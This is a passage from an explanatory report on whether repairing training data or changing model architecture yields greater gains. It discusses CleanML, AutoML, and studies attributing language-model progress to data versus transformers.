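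The same problem affects the comparison for wrong labels. The best combination of cleaning and model beat a three-layer neural network trained on uncleaned data in 11 of 13 cases. But cleaning the training labels helped in only 3 of 13 cases when the model could be chosen separately for cleaned and uncleaned data. Much of the advantage over the neural network therefore probably came from the choice of model.

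*REIN* (2023), a later benchmark, criticises CleanML for not comparing repaired data with a fully correct version and for leaving out AutoML, software that searches for a good combination of preprocessing, model and settings. AutoML can work around bad data by choosing models that are less sensitive to errors, relying on columns with fewer errors, or averaging the predictions of several models. On CleanML's datasets, AutoML usually does about as well with the original data as with the cleaned data. But many of those datasets contain few errors, and cleaning still helps when errors are common.

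Most AutoML systems treat the data as fixed, according to *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). The paper's system instead searches for a good sequence of cleaning steps, judging each sequence by how well a pretrained model for tables performs on the cleaned data. The paper also notes that no single cleaning strategy is best for every kind of data problem. This agrees with CleanML, where results varied more between datasets than between models.

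Some contests also fix the model and let entrants change only the data. In a competition that Ng launched in 2021, entrants removed mislabelled examples, added altered copies of images and made similar edits, which improved accuracy by more than 20%. DataPerf, DataComp and DataComp-LM apply the same idea to other tasks. These contests can show which way of preparing data works best, but not whether changing the model would have helped more.

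### How much language-model progress came from data?

Language models have improved while both their data and their architectures were changing, so several researchers have tried to estimate how much each contributed. An older estimate, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, attributed 60% to 95% of the gains to increased compute and training data, and 5% to 40% to new algorithms. Epoch AI later acknowledged in a newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that such estimates mostly failed to separate better data from better algorithms, which makes them hard to use for this purpose. If a company filtered its web pages more carefully, these estimates would count the benefit as algorithmic progress.

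The regression in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) has a similar limitation because it doesn't separate the effects of better data from those of a better architecture. It divides benchmark gains among compute, progress shared across the industry and advantages specific to one company, and both data and architecture could contribute to either of the last two.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, has the experiment closest to a fair comparison. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

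1. They trained small models from scratch on combinations of recipe and text, including all 49 possible pairs at one level of compute.
2. They used the same tokenizer for every model, and for each combination they looked for the best balance between the size of the model and the amount of text.
3. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't compare how well the models predicted text, since each had learned from different text.
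4. They calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to reach the same score.

At the largest scale tested, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, while switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. On this evidence, better data contributed about three times as much as better models.

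Patel and Han found that improvements to the recipe and to the text were mostly independent. The sum of one number for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores across the 49 pairs. Measured in compute, however, the gains seem to overlap. If they were fully independent, changing both should be worth about 44 times as much compute (12.0 for the text × 3.7 for the recipe). The measured gain from changing both was 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over six years, which is only slightly more than the gain from the text alone. These estimates are noisy, though, and most of the 49 scores came from a single training run each.

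In this experiment, Patel and Han equalised only training compute and didn't count the work of building each collection of text or developing each recipe. The benchmarks also favour a certain kind of text. The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmark questions are in ordinary English prose. A programming test could have given a very different ranking.

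The biggest limitation is that the largest training runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, about 400 million times fewer than the 2026 regression's estimate for GPT-4.5. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models because they have enough capacity to learn from text of mixed quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages many times, which works less well than training on a larger, slightly worse collection.

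### A different answer from a different starting point

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute most of the efficiency gains in language models to architecture. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that these models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first undid individual innovations, such as a newer way of representing word order, in a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of these innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

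They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that many language models used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can refer back to any earlier token directly. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes a bigger training run.

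Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the scale of models from 2023 and could account for a total improvement of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, or about 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Another 16% came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text, but this rule does not cover the quality of the text.

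They estimated from other research that better data selection was worth at most a factor of three, but left it out of the total because they considered the estimate too uncertain. Counting the full factor of three would give data about 12% of the credit.

| | Patel and Han | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | GPT-2, a transformer | LSTMs |
| Was data quality part of the comparison? | Yes | No |
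| Largest source of progress | Better text, a factor of 12.0 | The transformer, a factor of 352 |
| Largest experiments (operations) | 10¹⁹ | About 10¹⁸, extended to 10²³ by calculation |

The two studies don't really contradict each other, because Patel and Han started after the most important change in architecture, and Gundlach and colleagues left data quality out of their total. They roughly agree about the period both cover, since both found that changes to the transformer after its invention were worth less than a factor of ten at small scales.

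Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains from the innovations they tested overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7, but combining the innovations gave only 7.9. The gains from a data repair and an architecture change may overlap too, so adding separate measurements together could overstate their combined effect.

Epoch AI's newsletter concludes that better data and the transformer's growing advantage were both important, but that neither fully accounts for the estimated speed of progress. It calls Gundlach and colleagues' calculation a heroic extrapolation, because they trained LSTMs with fewer than 10¹⁷ operations and drew conclusions about training with 10²³. It adds that models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by an architecture whose advantage depends on scale.

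In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) goes further, arguing from experience in the field that better data has had far more effect than most of the recent changes to algorithms. Millidge makes exceptions for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and for midtraining, but notes that both depend heavily on the right datasets. The data also depends on the algorithms. A large collection of checkable problems was of little use until someone invented a way to train on it, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the two.

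These results are weak evidence about repairing individual examples, because none of them required anyone to find and correct a wrong label. The newer text datasets in Patel and Han's experiment came mostly from broader searches of the web and better rules for selecting pages. The strongest argument in Epoch AI's newsletter concerns distillation and synthetic data, which another model generates. One early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train.

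The filtering behind collections such as UltraFineWeb comes closest to attribution. UltraFineWeb used a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model's performance, which influence methods also try to estimate. But the classifier was used to choose pages for a new dataset, while a developer repairing a model usually starts from a specific fault.

### What data repair can't replace

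The move from LSTMs to transformers is the clearest case of a gain that data cleaning could not have matched. Both architectures can train on the same cleaned text, so it is hard to see how cleaning would close the gap between them, especially since the gap grows with compute.

Image recognition is another case, since ImageNet has long been a standard test. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that better algorithms for ImageNet were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. By comparison, Northcutt and colleagues described the improvement from removing suspicious ImageNet labels as moderate.

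Some architecture changes also make training possible rather than more efficient. Larger models can fail to train because their gradients become too large or because they run out of memory. Patel and Han argue that preventing such failures was the main achievement of recent work on models, and that their experiment was too small to measure this benefit. They did see a minor example when sudden jumps in the gradients disrupted their runs of the GPT-3 recipe on the Pile.

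Other faults can't be fixed by changing the architecture. If every fox in the training data has the label "dog", a better network will learn to call foxes dogs more reliably. In Northcutt and colleagues' study of test sets, larger networks reproduced more of the wrong labels. A new architecture also can't add the missing children to the hospital data or correct a chatbot's preference pair in which the accepted answer should have been a refusal.

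Whether a developer should repair the data or change the architecture usually depends on what is limiting the particular model, which is often easy to check. If two people label the same 100 examples and disagree about 20 of them, the labels are a serious problem whatever the architecture. If they agree on nearly all of them, and the model also makes many mistakes on its own training examples, the model may be too simple for the task.

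Raschka recommends alternating between work on the data and work on the model, and investing more in the data early on because every later model will benefit. CleanML gives this some support, since cleaning was more likely to help after Li and colleagues had chosen the best model for each dataset. The data is also worth revisiting after a model change because the most harmful examples can differ between models, as they did in Paulo and colleagues' experiments.

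### The missing experiment

None of the main studies of attribution-guided repair directly compares it with changing the architecture under an equal budget. Some use several architectures, but for other reasons. Myrtakis and colleagues, for example, used three kinds of network on their tabular datasets to see how well influence scores found bad examples, but they did not test whether a better network would have raised accuracy more than removing those examples.

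The nearest comparisons are with changes to the training procedure, such as Group DRO. D3M matched or beat Group DRO on most of Jain and colleagues' tasks, which is good evidence that attribution can compete with a model-side method on a fault both were designed to fix. Both approaches used the same architecture, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether repairing data helps more than changing the architecture.

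MIT CSAIL cites a related result on CIFAR-10 images with wrong labels. Simple methods that changed the dataset often produced much more accurate models than sophisticated ways of training on the noisy labels. The benchmark comes from Northcutt and colleagues' paper on confident learning, so it also served to promote their own method, which doesn't use influence scores.

A direct test could use CIFAR-10N, an image dataset with real labelling mistakes, for which there are many architectures to choose from. It would not need a large language model. One group could spend a fixed number of hours checking the images that influence scores rank highest, while another spends the same number of hours on the architecture. Both would have the same computing power and a test set that neither may edit. A third group could check images chosen by confident learning, and a fourth could check random ones.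 Without those last two groups, if the first group beat the second, that would show that checking labels was worthwhile, but not that influence scores had helped to choose which ones to check.
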